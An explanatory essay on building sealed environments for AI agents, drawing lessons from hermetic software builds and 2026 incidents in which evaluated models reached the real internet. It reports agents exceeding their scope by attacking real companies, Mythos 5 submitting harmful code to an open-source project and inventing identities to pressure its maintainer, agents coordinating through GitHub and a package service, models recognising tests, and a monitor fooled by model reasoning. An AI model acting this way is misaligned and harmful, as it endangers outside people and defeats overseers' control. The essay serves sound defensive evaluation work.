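In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the agent and its test. Anthropic argued that the prompt had misled the models, that they had used an open path instead of breaking out, and that they had pursued only the task they were given. It added that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real company, but warned against concluding much from three isolated cases.

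Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this diagnosis. In its September report, it blames not only the configuration but also two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

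The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool replies from its run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the signs but rarely did so while trying to finish the task.

They also restarted the transcripts from chosen points with small changes, to see what would have made each model behave differently.

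| Model | Change to the transcript | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of what is in scope, immediately before the next step | 0% stopped | 90% stopped |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three steps earlier | 0% stopped | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the real system that access is not permitted | 69% acted on the real site | 23% did, almost always only reading |
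| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% acted on the real site | 0% did |
| Research model | The name of the real company replaced with a fictitious one | 5.5% stopped within ten steps | 0% did |

The last row suggests that the research model's good behaviour was partly luck. In replays that started from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. In another set of replays, the researchers gave it a working command for ending an impossible task, and it always used the command within four steps of finding its target gone. Such a command might therefore have prevented this incident even with the internet connection open.

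These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the replays began with the model's earlier harmful actions already in the transcript, and another language model graded the results. In the longer replays, a language model also wrote the tools' replies, so those replays have the weaknesses of simulated tools. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute figures.

I think Anthropic's two diagnoses are compatible. Nobody outside could have been harmed without the open connection, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the connection alone doesn't explain why the agents carried on for hours instead of stopping to report a fault. Builders can learn from the replays that a clear boundary in the prompt helps a great deal, but that even a direct reminder lost more than half its effect three steps later.

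### A check from every machine

Anthropic's evaluations did not follow two rules for hermetic builds: block the network by default, and test the isolation itself. According to the prompt, the environment had no internet access, but nobody had made sure of this.

A simple test would have each machine try to reach an outside address before the run, and cancel the run if any succeeds. The test has to cover every machine. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent's own container had direct internet access. The research model, however, got out through the machines it had been told to attack, so a test that checked only its own machine could have passed. Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of gap in Bazel builds, where a tool that Bazel managed sometimes called another tool from the host.

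Isolation would also have made the name match harmless, because the real company's site would have been unreachable. But it would not have fixed the expired target or the broken command. The agents in those cases would have spent the rest of their runs searching a sealed network for a flag they couldn't reach, and their scores would have been a poor measure of their ability.

### Criticism and outside review

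Anthropic published its July findings a week after it began looking. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who welcomed the quick disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic's post lists such monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

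Irregular's account drew harsher criticism. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the company offered three explanations for the name match: human oversight, a real domain that was not widely known, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that only one of these can be the actual cause and that Irregular doesn't say which. The cause matters because Irregular proposes to keep rechecking its environments, which would help only if the match arose after the test was designed.

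A builder can avoid the problem by giving the fictional company an address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. An agent might infer from the ending that it is in an exercise, but builders of cyber evaluations usually disclose that in the prompt anyway.

OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed that models reached the public internet from Irregular's environments. Three competing developers seem to have inherited this problem from a shared supplier, much as most of the Bazel projects that relied on the host's tools had inherited theirs from a shared set of rules. Woodward also complains that Irregular's report gives no dates and no criteria for outsiders to verify the improvements.

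In July Anthropic was discussing a review of the incidents with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. By 9 September the two had signed an eight-week agreement that can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. If the eight weeks began around 9 September, they end in early November.

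In October Anthropic also gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Security practitioners quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagree about how much this will achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls it exactly the oversight people have been asking for, while Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people may well be enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a particular sandbox was sealed.

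### OpenAI's package service

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, sandboxed agents were allowed to use a package service that was connected to the internet, and they escaped through it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the service to communicate with one another in May and had caused an outage in early July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

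Coding agents need packages, and a service that only hands them out seems like a small, safe exception to a sealed environment. Engineers avoid this exception in hermetic builds by storing the packages before cutting off the network. If the builder of an agent environment does the same, no connected service remains when the agent starts. If every run also has its own read-only copy of the packages, one agent can't leave anything there for another to find.

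This would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents used and stopped them from exchanging messages through the service. It wouldn't protect against a fault in the sandbox software. It also has a drawback that Ding and colleagues measured in coding benchmarks, where correct answers failed because they used a package that nobody had stored. A builder can reduce this problem by storing many more packages than the expected solution needs.

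CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September.

### When the internet access was deliberate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag task in July 2026, with seven models and two imitation networks. The agents had internet access because AISI had switched it on, not because a network was misconfigured. AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, and a capable human attacker would have internet access too.

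In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

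The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the evaluation itself, a risk it had accepted with earlier models. It says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Some of AISI's prompts also gave agents the false impression that the task had no solution within its intended scope. AISI thinks this encouraged them to look outside that scope, but it doesn't fully explain why they did so, because some agents with correct instructions did the same.

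A joint review by AISI and Anthropic in October makes the prompts look even less important. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 often continued in AISI's experiments even after being told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. In every replay of the PyPI case, by contrast, one unambiguous line saying that the host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. The two sets of experiments involve different tasks and moments, but together they suggest that nobody should count on a warning to stop this model.

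AISI's design lacked the rule that network exceptions should be made by name. If the agents needed tools, AISI could have stored the tools in advance or opened the network only to a list of download sites. GitHub is a natural site to include, but allowing all of it would have left the most serious route open, because Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code there. Facebook's engineers dealt with this kind of problem by separating read-only bots from bots that write, and letting only the read-only bots onto the real social network. That separation is harder to enforce on the open web, where the evaluator doesn't control what a server does with a request.

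Access to public websites also violated the rule against sharing a writable service between runs. One of AISI's agents left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. In one of Anthropic's runs, Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Besides being dangerous, this sharing makes scores unreliable, because a later agent's score may partly reflect an earlier agent's work.

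Full isolation would have prevented all of this, but it would also have changed what the evaluations measured. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic evaluation, since real attackers rely on it. This is the same conflict between hermeticity and fidelity that Graves describes, except that choosing fidelity can now harm people outside the test. An evaluator could reasonably start with a sealed copy of the sites an attacker would use, and allow internet access only for tests that can't be run on the copy.

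### What the evaluators changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its external cyber evaluations and then set conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- **Network.** By default, the sandbox connects only to the model, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
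- **Trial escape.** The model tries to get out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- **Solvable tasks.** The evaluator confirms that the challenge has a solution.
- **Scope.** The prompt names the permitted targets and actions. It gives boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access").
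- **Monitoring.** A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves its scope.

The rule about wording is a small but sensible change. An instruction still applies when the configuration fails, but a claim becomes false and misleads the agent when a mistake is especially harmful. The trial escape goes further than most tests of a build's isolation, which only look for accidental dependencies.

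AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that the intended solution works to its cyber tests. It says all its other evaluations already had the finer network controls. Irregular promises to improve its documentation and log monitoring and to share information with its partners faster.

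Monitoring may be the least dependable of these measures. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour in the recorded incidents.

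## What software testing predicts for agents, and where the comparison fails

Build engineers were blocking the network, testing their isolation and naming each exception long before Anthropic and AISI adopted similar rules for cyber evaluations. Builders of agent environments may be able to borrow more from software testing than that. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An agent environment does for an agent what a test environment does for code.
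2. Test doubles fail mostly on changes of state, on errors and on calls that nobody foresaw.
3. Agents change state, run into errors and make calls that nobody foresaw.
4. Enforced isolation makes runs repeatable and contains their side effects.

If these predictions hold, builders should use private copies of real software where they can, and otherwise fakes checked with contract tests. They should reserve live services for a few supervised runs.

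### How well the premises hold

The premise about agents' behaviour is the safest. An agent that buys socks has to change the shop's records, and it may take any route to placing the order. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes a system for generating practice tasks, reports that some attempts needed far more tool calls than usual.

The cloud emulators and the simulated tools that confirmed an action without recording it are good evidence for the premise about test doubles. Wang and colleagues also report that their documentation-only simulator returned generic error messages where the real service had specific codes. "Mostly" is harder to defend, because researchers who compare a double with the real service tend to look for these faults, and because some failures, such as Starliner's clock error, didn't come from a faulty double.

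Isolation contains side effects more reliably than it makes runs repeatable. *PhGPO* (2026), on training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, gives both benefits as reasons for using simulated tools. But a language model simulating a tool may answer the same call differently the second time. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) addresses this by showing the simulator its earlier replies, so that it can reuse one for an equivalent call.

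The weakest premise is that software test environments are comparable to agent sandboxes. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four ways a practice environment can differ from the real one: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and how the reward is calculated. A payment test has rough equivalents of all four, with pass or fail as the reward. But an engineer decides what to do about a test result, while training changes the agent automatically.

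The conclusion also assumes that a more faithful environment produces a better agent, and at least one result suggests otherwise. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, reports that Simia's reinforcement learning worked better with simulated office tools than with the real tools of OfficeBench. The survey suggests that the simulated replies were more consistent and easier to explore. "Real" here presumably means the benchmark's own programs, not a live service. Fidelity probably matters less for training than for evaluation, where the score is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

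### Nobody knows the agent's calls in advance

Trenk and Bly allow a fake to be inaccurate in ways that won't affect the test. The builder of an agent environment can't rely on this without knowing which calls the agent will make, so the fake has to be accurate about almost everything.

Long runs make this much harder. If the fake answers each call faithfully with probability *f*, and errors are independent, the chance that it answers all *n* calls in a run faithfully is *f*ⁿ.

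| Fidelity per call | 3 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A fake with 99% fidelity per call is good enough for a payment test with three calls, which would run without an error 97% of the time. But in runs with 100 calls, it gives an agent at least one wrong response 63% of the time. For 97% of those longer runs to be free of errors, the fake would need 99.97% fidelity, or about one error in 3,300 calls.

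The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because a fake usually gets the same operations wrong every time, so errors cluster. If 1% of operations are always wrong and each run spreads its 100 calls over ten different operations, only about 10% of runs hit an error. Many errors are also harmless. If only one unfaithful reply in ten affects the task, 99% fidelity is as good as 99.9% would be if every error mattered.

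An agent that explores will also reach operations the builder never checked, where fidelity is likely to be lower. When the simulator is a language model, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* calls this hallucination drift. As the agent enters situations missing from the simulator's training data, the replies move away from what a real environment would return. Errors in the stored data also carry over to later calls.

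Contract tests help, but they can't easily show that a fake is good enough for long runs. To be 95% confident that the fake matches the real service on at least 99% of calls, a builder needs about 300 comparisons with no disagreements. For 99.97%, the builder needs nearly 10,000. The comparisons also have to resemble the calls that agents make, so the builder should take them from agent transcripts and repeat the process when a new model behaves differently.

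The harder an agent's calls are to predict, the stronger the case for giving it a private copy of the real software, which handles unforeseen calls with its own code. Builders who use fakes should apply Trenk and Bly's stricter standard, which is that for any input, a fake should return the same output and make the same state changes as the real implementation.

LOGIGEN offers a partial solution for services that exist only in the exercise. A language model writes business rules, such as those for a company's travel desk, and turns them into a database that rejects forbidden changes. The agent can add, look up and update records in any order, and a real database engine computes the result. The scoring code compares the final records with a target, ignoring IDs and timestamps. After training on such tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, up from 40.7%.

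However, the travel desk is fictional, so there is no real service to run a contract test against. When the database rejects a change, the agent also receives the rule it broke and a hint. Real services rarely provide this much help, and an agent may learn to depend on the hints.

### Training can reward the simulator's mistakes

Training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the fake is wrong.

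Suppose the sock shop's page hangs on one purchase in five. When it does, agent A always clicks "buy" again. Agent B checks the order history first, which takes longer, so it runs out of time on 2% of its attempts. If the simulated shop merges repeated orders, A scores 100% and B scores 98%, so training there favours A. In a real shop that accepts both orders, A buys two pairs whenever the page hangs and scores 80%, while B still scores 98%.

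*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses such reversals as its definition of exploitation. Writing *J* for an agent's average score, a simulator is exploitable if there are two agents A and B for which

*J*(A) > *J*(B) in the simulator, but *J*(B) > *J*(A) in reality.

The paper proves that on a large enough set of possible behaviours, at least one such pair always exists, unless the simulator ranks every behaviour exactly as reality does, or either the simulator or reality gives every behaviour the same score. Restricting the agent to a finite list of behaviours doesn't guarantee safety either. With faulty reward functions, by contrast, a safe imperfect substitute can exist when the list is finite.

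The theorem covers small, idealised environments with a finite number of states and actions. It doesn't establish that training will find the reversed pair, or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which a looser guarantee holds. That fits the arithmetic for long runs, since an agent has fewer chances to be misled by a simulator in a short run.

LOGIGEN includes a measured case, though with a simulated customer rather than a simulated tool. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer both times. They set the customer's "temperature", which controls how much its wording varies, to 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

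The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in a test, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score did not fall this way with DeepSeek as the customer. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

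LOGIGEN attributes the fall to phrases that drew extra hints or favourable answers from the predictable customer. The scores show only that the agent's skill had become specific to one simulator, which ordinary overfitting could also explain. Both customers were language models, so the experiment can't show how either agent would do with people. The 79.5% on τ²-Bench calls for similar caution, because DeepSeek played the customer in both training and that test.

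The result also complicates the argument from precedent, because software engineers want a test to give the same outcome each time, and here the more repeatable customer produced the more fragile agent. Builders can vary the attempts and still keep them repeatable if they treat the variation as a declared input. Each attempt could use a recorded random seed that determines the customer's character, the stock and the order in which problems occur. The builder could then repeat any attempt exactly, while the agent would face different conditions in each new one.

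Builders can also look for exploitation directly, using two checks that ordinary code doesn't need. They can test the agent during training on a second simulator, built by a different team or model, and stop training when the scores on the two simulators start to diverge. They can also replay the highest-scoring attempts on a private copy of the real service, where a purchase that succeeded only because of a fault in the fake would fail.

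### The agent may know that it is being tested

Trenk and Bly write that the system under test "shouldn't even be able to tell" a fake from the real implementation. For most code this only describes good fidelity, because developers would have no reason to make a payment program act differently when it detects a fake.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known exception. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on laboratory rollers. The software ran the emission controls in full only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring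 equipment.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that check on purpose, and anyone who could read the source code could have found it. Developers don't write a similar check into a language model, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of one in the internal states of all six open-weight models it examined. In the models with published intermediate versions, these signs were present before any fine-tuning, grew stronger during the first stage and then stayed about the same.

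**How well models recognise tests.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

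These results depend partly on the method. Every judge found transcripts written by Claude models more like real use than those by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. A poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. The researchers treat the results as an upper limit because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted.

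Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, while a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These figures are lower limits on how often the models suspected a test, because a model may suspect one without mentioning it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI writes that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing thoughts about being tested, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight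 reasoning models.

The effect can also go in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its conduct, but worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, as some models did when they mistook real systems for simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) think Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models in their simulations partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of one set of experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

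They recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has said it is in a simulation, since some models say this in real use too. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is in a simulation. Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for watching it, because six of the seven models in their comparison often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said the attack would harm real people.

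Making simulated tests more realistic helps, but so far not enough. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this in Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and the tools for the model under test. In the first, the simulator drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticises anything that looks artificial and picks the most convincing version. In the second, the tested model works inside the software of a real coding product, such as Claude Code.

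To measure the effect, they showed each model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the test. A test that perfectly imitated real use would score about 50%.

| Model | Standard tests | With refined messages | Standard coding tests | Inside real coding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
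| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

In coding tests, using both methods worked better than using either alone. The figures for refined messages may overstate how well that method works, because the same model helps to improve the test and then judges it. The refined tests also drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5.

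The added realism changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard tests but often went along when the refined tests placed the harm inside routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved less worryingly in the refined tests, which lacked the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic action. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

Souly and colleagues help to explain why realism has had limited success. They distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an odd reply from a tool, from suspicion caused by the task. They built an imitation of Claude Code that copied its tools and message formats, and ran ordinary coding tasks from their colleagues' real work in it. Most models did no better than chance at telling the imitation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task gave the model a chance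 to sabotage safety research, all the models they compared rated the imitation as more test-like than real use.

Private copies of real software should make an agent much less suspicious of its environment, because the replies come from the real program. They don't help when the task itself looks like a trap. A builder can choose less suspicious tasks, but some dangers arise only in situations an agent rarely meets in ordinary work.

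Software testing offers little help here, but emissions testing offers more. The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring the same cars in ordinary use. Developers can likewise compare how an agent behaves in tests with how it behaves in deployment, if they keep suitable records and their customers' privacy allows it. But they learn about a difference only after the agent has begun real work.

### A build sandbox doesn't expect an opponent

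Google's limits on small tests and Bazel's sandbox only catch mistakes, whereas an agent in a cyber evaluation is told to look for weaknesses. A sandbox that has worked with compilers for years may therefore fail soon after an agent starts using it.

This is a good reason not to reuse the software, but the rules still apply. Blocking the network by default is right for both compilers and agents, although agents need a stronger block. Sandbox builders should enforce it outside any machine the agent can control, and add a second barrier in case the agent defeats the first. Cloud companies are a better model for the machinery itself, since they have long run programs from customers they don't trust on shared hardware. Facebook's isolated bots are another useful precedent, since some of them were meant to break the platform's rules.

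In their follow-up experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues had a language model without internet access write a reply to each of the agents' tool calls instead of carrying out the call, so an attack could succeed only in the simulation.

For dangerous experiments, there is a reason to reverse the usual order of preference and choose a simulated tool over a private copy. An agent that takes over a private copy of real software may be able to use its flaws to attack the sandbox, while a simulated tool's written reply gives the agent much less to work with. Simulated tools are also less realistic, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave out GPT-6 Astra as a result.

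### Nobody can copy the open web

A sandbox builder can install shop software on a sealed machine, but can't reproduce Amazon's warehouse, its sellers or the rest of the web. An agent that researches today's news or compares prices across unfamiliar sites needs pages that nobody has chosen in advance, so the preferred option of running the real software on a sealed machine isn't available for these tasks.

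But many browser tasks need far less than the whole web. WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, runs its own shop, discussion forum and code-hosting site on open-source software that real sites also use. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that DreamGym (Chen and colleagues, 2026) improved agents' performance on a smaller version of WebArena by training them only with a language model that predicted the result of each action. The agents learned something useful without using the real web or WebArena's sites, which then served as a more faithful test.

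For research tasks, a builder can save a large collection of pages and give the agent a search tool that covers only those. This keeps scores comparable from month to month, but the pages go out of date, and the agent can't follow a link to a page that nobody saved. If the task needs current pages, a separate service can fetch them and keep a copy of each one. The service should accept only named sites and refuse to submit forms. Even then, reading a page can have side effects, and an agent can send information out in the address it requests.

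The remaining tasks need the live web, despite the costs and risks that Li, Jin and colleagues list in their survey. A few supervised runs can reveal differences between the web and the builder's imitation, but they can't show that the imitation is highly accurate, since even 300 comparisons are only a start. They also can't give an agent much practice, so builders should expect agents to be less reliable on the open web than their scores in a sealed environment suggest.

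### Hermetic rules for agent environments

The rules for a hermetic build carry over with some changes. The last two rows have no equivalent among them.

| Rule for builds | Rule for agent environments | Main cost | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare everything that can change the result | Also declare the version and prompt of any simulated tool, the clock and the random seed | Regular updates, or the environment goes stale | Undeclared compilers in Bazel builds |
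| Give every step the same environment | Start each attempt from the same saved state, apart from planned variation | Time and storage for resets | Meta's used-up test accounts |
| Fetch and store outside files beforehand | Store packages and web pages before the agent starts, including some the expected solution doesn't need | Storage, and rejected answers if something is missing | SWE-bench Pro's missing Go packages |
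| Block the network, with named exceptions | Allow a connection only to the model, and separate reading from writing in any exception | Less realistic tasks | AISI's July evaluation |
| Show each step only its declared inputs | Remove answers as well as undeclared files | Less of the history a developer would use | SWE-bench's later commits |
| Stop if the sandbox can't start | Cancel the run if any barrier or monitor is missing | Lost runs | Bazel's silent switch to a weaker sandbox |
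| Control who can write to the shared cache | Give runs no shared storage that an agent can write to | Duplicate copies | OpenAI's package service |
| Make the hermetic choice the default | Have suppliers deliver environments sealed, and require a reason for opening them | Staff time for reviewing exceptions | Irregular's environments |
| Test the isolation | Try to get out from every machine before the run | Expert time, repeated for stronger models | Anthropic's open connection |
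| None | Check a trained agent with a second simulator or a private copy | A second environment to build and maintain | LOGIGEN's predictable customer |
| None | Measure how easily models recognise the test, and compare with real use | Access to records of real use | GPT-6 Astra's exclusion from AISI's experiments |

A small team that can't do all of this should start with the network and shared storage, because mistakes there can harm people outside the test. If the agent only practises office tasks with invented data, both take fairly little work. Checking the fakes takes more work and has to continue for as long as the team uses them.
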